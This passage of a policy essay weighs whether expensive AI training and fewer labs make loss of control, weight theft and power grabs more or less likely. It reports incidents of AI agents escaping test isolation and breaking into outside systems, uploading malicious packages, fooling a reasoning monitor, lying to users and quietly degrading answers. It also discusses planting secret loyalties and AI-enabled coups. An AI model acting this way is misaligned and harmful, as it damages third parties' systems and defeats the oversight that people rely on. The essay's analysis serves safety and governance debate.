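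OpenAI's isolation of thousands of agents thus depended on one shared component, which was a single point of failure within the lab. The attack also shows that the number of labs is a poor measure of how many chances there are for something to go wrong, since one lab gave tens of thousands of agents a chance to misbehave in one experiment.

The incident doesn't show that an escaped system would be impossible to stop. The agents were trying to pass a test, and their activity died down after many of their runs ended on 12 July. We also can't tell from it whether rival labs could have contained them. METR's investigation left out earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

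OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, and two days later its rival Anthropic began checking its own tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the check covered 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest of these break-ins was in April. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed. In August Anthropic found a fourth break-in, dating from January, among transcripts that its search had missed.

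These incidents support both sides of the argument about having several labs. Two leading labs suffered the same kind of failure within about six months, which suggests that their failures are correlated. But the immediate causes differed. OpenAI's agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, while Anthropic's models used an internet connection that a misconfiguration had left open. A single outside company built the tests in which all four of Anthropic's cases occurred.

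At the same time, one lab's disclosure led another to discover break-ins that had gone unnoticed for months. A single lab would have had no rival's accident to learn from. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published by Planned Obsolescence, one of METR's investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and perhaps the last one. Several labs produce more such warnings than one does, but the warnings are useful only while the accidents remain small enough to survive.

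### Whether a larger lab fails more often

Under the weakest-link formula, losing labs reduces risk if p, each lab's chance of failure, stays the same for those that remain, but a rise in p can cancel the reduction. Five labs with a 2 per cent chance of failure each carry the same total risk as two labs with 4.9 per cent each, or one lab with 9.6 per cent.

A rise of that size is possible, because a lab that takes over its rivals' chips and customers also takes over much of their activity. If every training run and every group of agents has its own small chance of going wrong, merging two labs leaves the total risk about the same. Anthropic's four incidents involved four different models, so a single lab had already run this risk several times.

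But a larger lab can afford more supervision. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no other cases as serious. A small developer could hardly have paid for that search, though it would also have had fewer transcripts to check.

Models don't seem to behave steadily worse as they become more capable. Anthropic recreated, in a simulation, an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, where 15 real systems installed it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates may not predict behaviour elsewhere, because they come from a simulation and the models acted harmfully only after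 stating that their surroundings weren't real. Anthropic had also seen no warning of misbehaviour this severe in its testing before release.

Even if the chance of failure, p, falls as labs grow, the damage from each failure may rise, because a stronger model can find flaws that a weaker one would miss and a dominant lab's model runs in more places. If the chance of failure halves but the average failure does twice as much harm, the expected harm stays the same.

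### Stealing the weights

Anyone who steals a frontier model saves the four to ten months that followers usually need to match it. The lab can no longer enforce its safeguards on the stolen copy, as with published weights. Theft therefore adds to the risk of misuse, and to the risk of loss of control if the new owner is careless.

Two security incidents came to light in October 2026. In one, ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder behind a television. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly taken model weights, source code or customer data. If the charge is true, an insider tried to record secrets, but that is far from copying a model.

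In the other incident, the security start-up Cathedral used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details and internal messages, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*. Anthropic said that Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, and that Anthropic cut off the access the same day. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which summarises the Washington Post's reporting, adds that Cathedral did not reach model weights or the code of Anthropic's AI systems, so the break-in is weak evidence of how well Anthropic protects its weights.

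It does reveal a shared weakness, because Cathedral got in through commercial software that several companies use. Outsiders had earlier gained access in a similar way to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected users. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces their access to a breach at Mercor, a contractor that handles data for several AI companies, which in turn resulted from a breach at the software supplier LiteLLM. The outsiders could use the model but, as far as is known, did not get its weights. Five labs offer less variety in security than they seem to if they all rely on the same suppliers.

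Fewer labs would mean fewer places to steal model weights from. Forethought's note on a single Western project adds that such a project could spend more on security, but would also be a more valuable target and might provoke earlier and more serious attacks. Suppose each of five labs has a 10 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a year. The chance of at least one theft is 41 per cent if the labs' failures are independent, and 25 per cent if the correlation is 0.5. Merging the five would therefore make theft more likely only if the merged lab were at least two and a half to four times as likely to have its weights stolen as each of the originals. Attacks by a determined government might raise the risk that much, but attacks by ordinary criminals probably wouldn't.

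### Rivals and other inspectors

The main reply to the urn argument is that rival labs find one another's faults. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and the reviews of July 2026 show that even news of a rival's accident can help. But that help depended on OpenAI's decision to publish. A lab worried about lawsuits or about losing customers to its rivals could keep quiet about an accident that outsiders hadn't noticed.

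A lab's model is also an imperfect check on a rival's model. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others' answers to exam questions, it overrated less accurate models, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too, and underrated more accurate ones. So a trailing lab that relied on its own model to check the leader's could miss shared faults and object to correct behaviour. Model-based checks can fail outside exams too. One of Anthropic's experimental monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because it accepted the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated.

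People outside the labs can do some of this work without training a frontier model. METR estimates that its investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of access to AI models, less than a thousandth of the cost of the Grok 4 training run. So if the labs give outsiders access, high training costs don't have to exclude them from safety work, as Konwinski fears they will.

But OpenAI controlled the access. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost, except where it notes otherwise. METR also admits that it considered the risk of discouraging other labs from inviting investigators. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR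 wants for thorough investigations, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models involved and search their training data.

Testing bodies can have accidents too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that in August AISI, the British government's testing body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during an AISI test. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. Every organisation that tests a dangerous model without its usual safeguards gives it another opportunity to do harm.

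When there are several labs, customers, governments and researchers can compare their safety records and take their business or talent elsewhere, which gives each lab a reason to admit inspectors. If rising training costs left only one lab, it could refuse inspectors and lose little, so they would probably need a legal right to enter.

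## Whether costly training concentrates power dangerously

Warnings about concentrated power in AI often don't distinguish between market power, political influence and a power grab. A lab that can turn inspectors away has a lot of power, but that alone is not a power grab, which is the only one of the three that counts as a catastrophe in the sense used here.

A company has market power if it can charge more, or offer less, because its customers have no alternative. It has political influence if it can shape laws, government contracts and public opinion. It can have plenty of both while courts can still break it up and voters can still remove the politicians who favour it. After a power grab those remedies no longer work, because the people in charge don't need customers or votes and nobody can force them to give the power back.

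Market power could still lead to a power grab in stages. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a path that begins with expensive AI. If the best systems keep requiring huge amounts of capital and secret knowledge, a few companies end up supplying much of the world's mental work. Governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals exempt these companies from ordinary rules, which helps them buy up energy, logistics and other industries. Security worries then draw them into partnership with the state. Eventually they can disrupt a country as a national strike does, by cutting off systems it relies on.

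Carvalho presents this as an unlikely extreme and notes that it depends on how cheaply others can catch up. Open-weight models are four to ten months behind, so a country that lost access could switch to a slightly worse model. But another of Carvalho's mechanisms works even if catching up is cheap. Elites have always needed other people as workers and soldiers, which gave those people some bargaining power. If machines do the work and the fighting, people lose that power no matter how many companies sell the machines.

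A financial crash could speed up the early stages of this concentration of power. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant firms could absorb weakened rivals after a bust like that of the railroads, unless regulators act first. Costly training makes a bust more dangerous for the weaker labs because they have committed to years of chip payments whether or not their revenue keeps growing.

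### How a small group could do it

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could make it easier to seize power. Rising training costs affect each differently.

A coup needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, but a leader could replace them with AI systems trained to obey one person. These systems only have to be good enough for the job, not the best in the world, so once a government can buy them, the number of labs and the leading lab's advantage don't matter much. The main protection is a rule about whose orders the systems follow, such as one requiring military AI to reject unlawful commands.

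A developer could also give AI systems a secret loyalty. The report's example is military robots that pass every security test, then carry out a coup once the army deploys them. How easily someone could plant such a loyalty depends mostly on how a lab is run, especially on whether a chief executive or a few engineers can change a model's training without colleagues noticing. Outsiders are more likely to find it if there are more labs, because rivals have the skill and motive to look. The report therefore recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. But competition can also make secret loyalties easier to plant, because an executive in a close race has an excuse for skipping checks.

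Of the ways AI could concentrate power, costly training most directly affects exclusive access to the strongest systems. A few people with that access could use superhuman skill at hacking, strategy or weapons design to gain power step by step. This risk depends on how much more capable their systems are than everyone else's, and only indirectly on the number of labs.

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, explains how a small lead could become overwhelming. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. If AI greatly accelerates AI research, a few months will contain much more progress. For example, if research becomes ten times faster, a four-month lead will contain as much progress as 40 months once did. Police and armies will increasingly need AI to defend against AI, and in Cotra's scenario only the leading company's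 system is good enough. Everyone would then have to rely on that company's AI for protection from the company itself. This scenario requires very fast progress. If the acceleration is mild, the other companies' systems stay close enough to the leader's to be useful for defense.

A power grab could also end in loss of control over AI. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that plotters would have to trust their AI systems to carry out the coup and couldn't easily use other people to supervise those systems. If the systems had goals of their own, the coup would give them an unusually good opportunity to pursue those goals.

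### From fifty labs to five, and from five to one

Shrinking the field from fifty labs to five probably helps a would-be usurper less than shrinking it from five to one, even though it removes far more competitors. If all labs have equal resources, the rivals of any one lab together have 49 times its resources in a field of fifty and four times in a field of five. Either is enough to resist it, but a sole lab has no rivals.

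Detection follows a similar pattern. Suppose that each rival has a chance d of finding a secret loyalty in a lab's systems. If rivals search independently, the chance that all of them miss it in a field of N labs is

(1 − d)ᴺ⁻¹

In the table, d is 50 per cent. In the third column, rivals' failures have a correlation of 0.5, since labs tend to share blind spots. The last column keeps that correlation and adds a 2 per cent chance that any given lab plants a secret loyalty. All these inputs are invented for illustration.

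| Labs | All rivals miss it, if independent | All rivals miss it, if correlated | At least one loyalty is planted and missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | below 0.01% | 25% | 22% |
| 5 | 6% | 28% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 2.0% |

Going from fifty labs to five hardly weakens detection and removes 45 possible plotters, so the overall risk falls sharply. Going from five to one eliminates outside detection. The last column doesn't rise at that point only because its figures rest on the assumption that the people running a monopoly are no more likely to plot than anyone else. If they are over 40 per cent more likely, a monopoly is more dangerous than five labs. They might well be, because success would bring them more and no rival could catch them.

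Five labs can still offer less protection than one might expect, because two of them could conspire. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Google DeepMind together had 54 per cent of the top five labs' compute at the end of 2025, more than the other three combined. But those two had only about a fifth to a quarter of the world's AI compute.

### The case against a single project

In their note on a single Western AGI project, Hadshar and Davidson argue that a merger would remove the competitors best able to expose wrongdoing and would also change who can use advanced AI. Labs sell their best models partly because customers would otherwise go to a rival. A monopoly could keep its best systems to itself, which would leave everyone else weaker by comparison.

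A merger would also bring the project closer to the government. Forethought expects AGI developers to work closely with the US government in any case, but several labs would have to share the president's attention. A single project would get more of the state's resources and be less independent of it, which would partly combine two centres of power.

Hadshar and Davidson think legal safeguards, such as bans on lobbying or investing in the media, are weaker than competition. Competing labs must sell access to survive, whereas a monopoly sells it because of a policy that someone can reverse.

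They weigh these drawbacks against the benefit of less racing between Western labs. They think regulation could achieve some of that without a merger, and that competition sometimes improves safety, as when labs scrutinise one another or publish safety research to look responsible. They therefore guess that a merger would do net harm. They would change their minds if the government could secure one project but not several, if China lacked the chips to respond by speeding up, or if the danger of losing control of AI outweighed the danger of concentrated power. They doubt the last of these, partly because they put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, lower than many others do. They also think the number of projects matters less than how well they are run.

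They also mention an unusual case in which a merger would spread power. If competing American labs would otherwise get so far ahead of China that the United States could dominate the world, the bureaucracy of a merged project might slow them enough to prevent that.

Many of the objections in the online discussion came from readers more worried about loss of control. One thought a merger would slow progress massively and that the note should have counted this as a benefit. One author called the position reasonable but did not want a slowdown that came from bureaucracy and made the project less competent. Another reader thought people could wait a few years for access to AI, and that anyone who worried about the delay had misjudged the stakes. The authors replied that they feared the imbalance between people with advanced AI and people without it, which could make totalitarianism more likely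 even over a short period. A third reader expected the US president to give the project to somebody who didn't care about the dangers.

The longest exchange began when a critic argued that each additional project adds another chance of catastrophe. One author replied that a single good lab might protect the rest by sharing a way to make AI reliably pursue intended goals, by proving that standard training produces power-seeking systems, or by showing that careful development can be profitable. The critic estimated the chance that each of these would meaningfully change catastrophic risk, if it happened, at 75, 30 and 20 per cent respectively, but doubted that companies would share valuable secrets with competitors.

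Both became somewhat more pessimistic about market pressure after customers kept using new models that lied to them. The author was by then more worried about racing, but still thought that two projects were probably better than either one or six. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against a single project, also concedes that decentralised development may make it harder to maintain safety standards.

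### Models that never leave the lab

Even without a merger, a lab can have exclusive access to a powerful system by not releasing it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who describe a debate at both companies about reserving future frontier models for internal use. Many employees no longer believe anyone can release the strongest models safely, and some people inside and outside the labs question whether to train new models at all. The gap between released and unreleased models is already large. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

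Withholding a model protects against misuse by outsiders, but much less against loss of control, since unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Withholding models also makes a power grab easier. Five labs with secret models could perhaps check one another, but auditors, universities and governments would fall behind all five.

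In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) expects the gap between internal and public models to widen even if no lab adopts secrecy as a policy. Preparing a release requires safeguards, legal review and extra training in skills such as designing presentations, none of which a lab needs when it uses a model to build the next one. As progress accelerates, this work sets the lab back further, and income from current models looks small compared with the reward for reaching superintelligence first.

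The high cost of training probably discourages such secrecy for now, because a lab that needs customers' money to pay for chips has to sell them something good. That pressure would weaken if investors or a government funded several years of development without much revenue.

Konwinski objects to what he calls a "permissioned frontier", where a few companies decide who may work on the most advanced AI and which research they may do. His example is an Anthropic policy under which its models could quietly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. Researchers criticised the company for not telling those users, and it reversed the policy. Konwinski thinks the main fault was that Anthropic assumed the decision was its to make. The episode was far less serious than a coup, but it involved a model serving its maker's interests without the user's knowledge, as a secret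 loyalty would.

A lab's own staff can also restrain its leaders. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that elite researchers are leading a revolt at their companies. Executives have to take these researchers seriously because they can't build frontier models without them. As AI takes over more of the research, executives will depend on them less, just as a general with AI-controlled weapons depends less on soldiers. Some of the employees Mills spoke to already fear that executives will put profit before safety.

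### Holding a few firms to account

Someone who fears a power grab might still prefer to have few AI companies, on the grounds that a democratic state can supervise a few large ones better than many small ones. Officials know who runs the large companies, and a regulator can learn each one's methods in detail. Companies with data centres and thousands of employees also can't easily move beyond the regulator's jurisdiction. A plot at one of fifty obscure labs might go unnoticed for longer, though it would also be less likely to succeed.

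The White House accord of September 2026 supports only part of this argument. Having only a few companies to deal with probably made the accord easier to arrange, but it did not make the government hold them to account. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, notes that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, complains that a handful of executives and officials are making these decisions in private, with no political accountability. Austin cites a poll in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent wanted a pause in AI development and data centre construction.

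Having fewer AI companies would also help a government that wanted to misuse AI. If high costs leave only two or three, a president who wants systems that obey him personally has fewer companies to pressure or take over. One reader of Cotra's essay considers partial or full nationalisation much more likely than a company overpowering the state. After nationalisation, the executive branch could control which models anyone may release and whose interests they serve.

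Having several labs makes it harder for a president to take control of them only if at least one can refuse and stay in business, which depends more on the courts than on the cost of training. A small number of labs is easier to inspect, and inspection does not put them under one person's control if the inspectors report to the legislature and the courts as well as the president. If the inspectors report only to the president, the president could use close supervision to take control of the labs.

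### Sharing access without adding labs

Cotra considers keeping several companies at similar levels of AI capability as a protection against a power grab, but points out that a close race leaves less time for safety work. Some proposals therefore allow for only a few leading labs and aim to narrow the gap between those labs and everyone else.

Cotra would require companies to offer for sale any model they use internally. Amodei had suggested that a lab wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel would add a narrower requirement than Cotra's, that the public must have had access to the model for at least 90 days before the lab uses it this way. Patel argues that if the model's safeguards are too weak for the public, they are certainly too weak for building its successor.

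Patel's rule would slow the growth of a lab's lead, but it wouldn't stop a chief executive from using an unreleased model for hacking or political strategy. Cotra's rule would, if someone enforced it. Both rules would make powerful systems available to more people who might misuse them. Patel suggests that labs could add safeguards and make the public version refuse frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to catch up. But this would also hold back domestic rivals and independent researchers, so the safer version would do less to balance power.

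Access also has to include enough computing power. A lab that sells its best model to everybody but runs ten times as many copies as all its customers combined still has a large advantage. A rule about access would therefore have to cover which model outsiders get, how much they can use it, and at what price. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best.

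Hadshar and Davidson also suggest making the leader sell rival developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold, and a tenfold gap corresponds to

ln 10 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.85 years

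or about ten months. At today's pace the rule would hardly help, because followers usually catch up sooner than that. If progress became ten times faster, the same tenfold gap would open in a month. The rule would therefore have most effect in the situation that worries Cotra. But each sale would create another copy for thieves to steal, and rivals would need enough chips to run what they bought.

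A government that merged the labs could limit the single project to the initial training and safety testing of models. Private companies would then refine and sell nearly up-to-date versions. Several companies could stay in the field with only one frontier training run to pay for, which could appeal to governments as costs rise. The project would still get each model first, and it could train a hidden loyalty into the model before sharing the weights, so the companies would need the right and the means to search for one.

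Konwinski wants governments, philanthropists and companies to fund a research commons with large computing resources and access to the best models. He accepts that its budget would not match those of the largest labs. So it couldn't balance their power by itself, but its researchers could look for hidden loyalties and dangerous behaviour if labs had to give them the models. They would need access that a lab couldn't withdraw after an embarrassing finding.

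Cotra's other proposal, which would apply equally to one lab or fifty, is to require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Companies would also need internal controls that make it difficult for a chief executive to secretly train the models to do something else. A third party would verify compliance, and it would have to see how labs train their models, since a model with a secret loyalty would behave well in ordinary tests. The third party's staff would need protection from dismissal by both the lab and the president.
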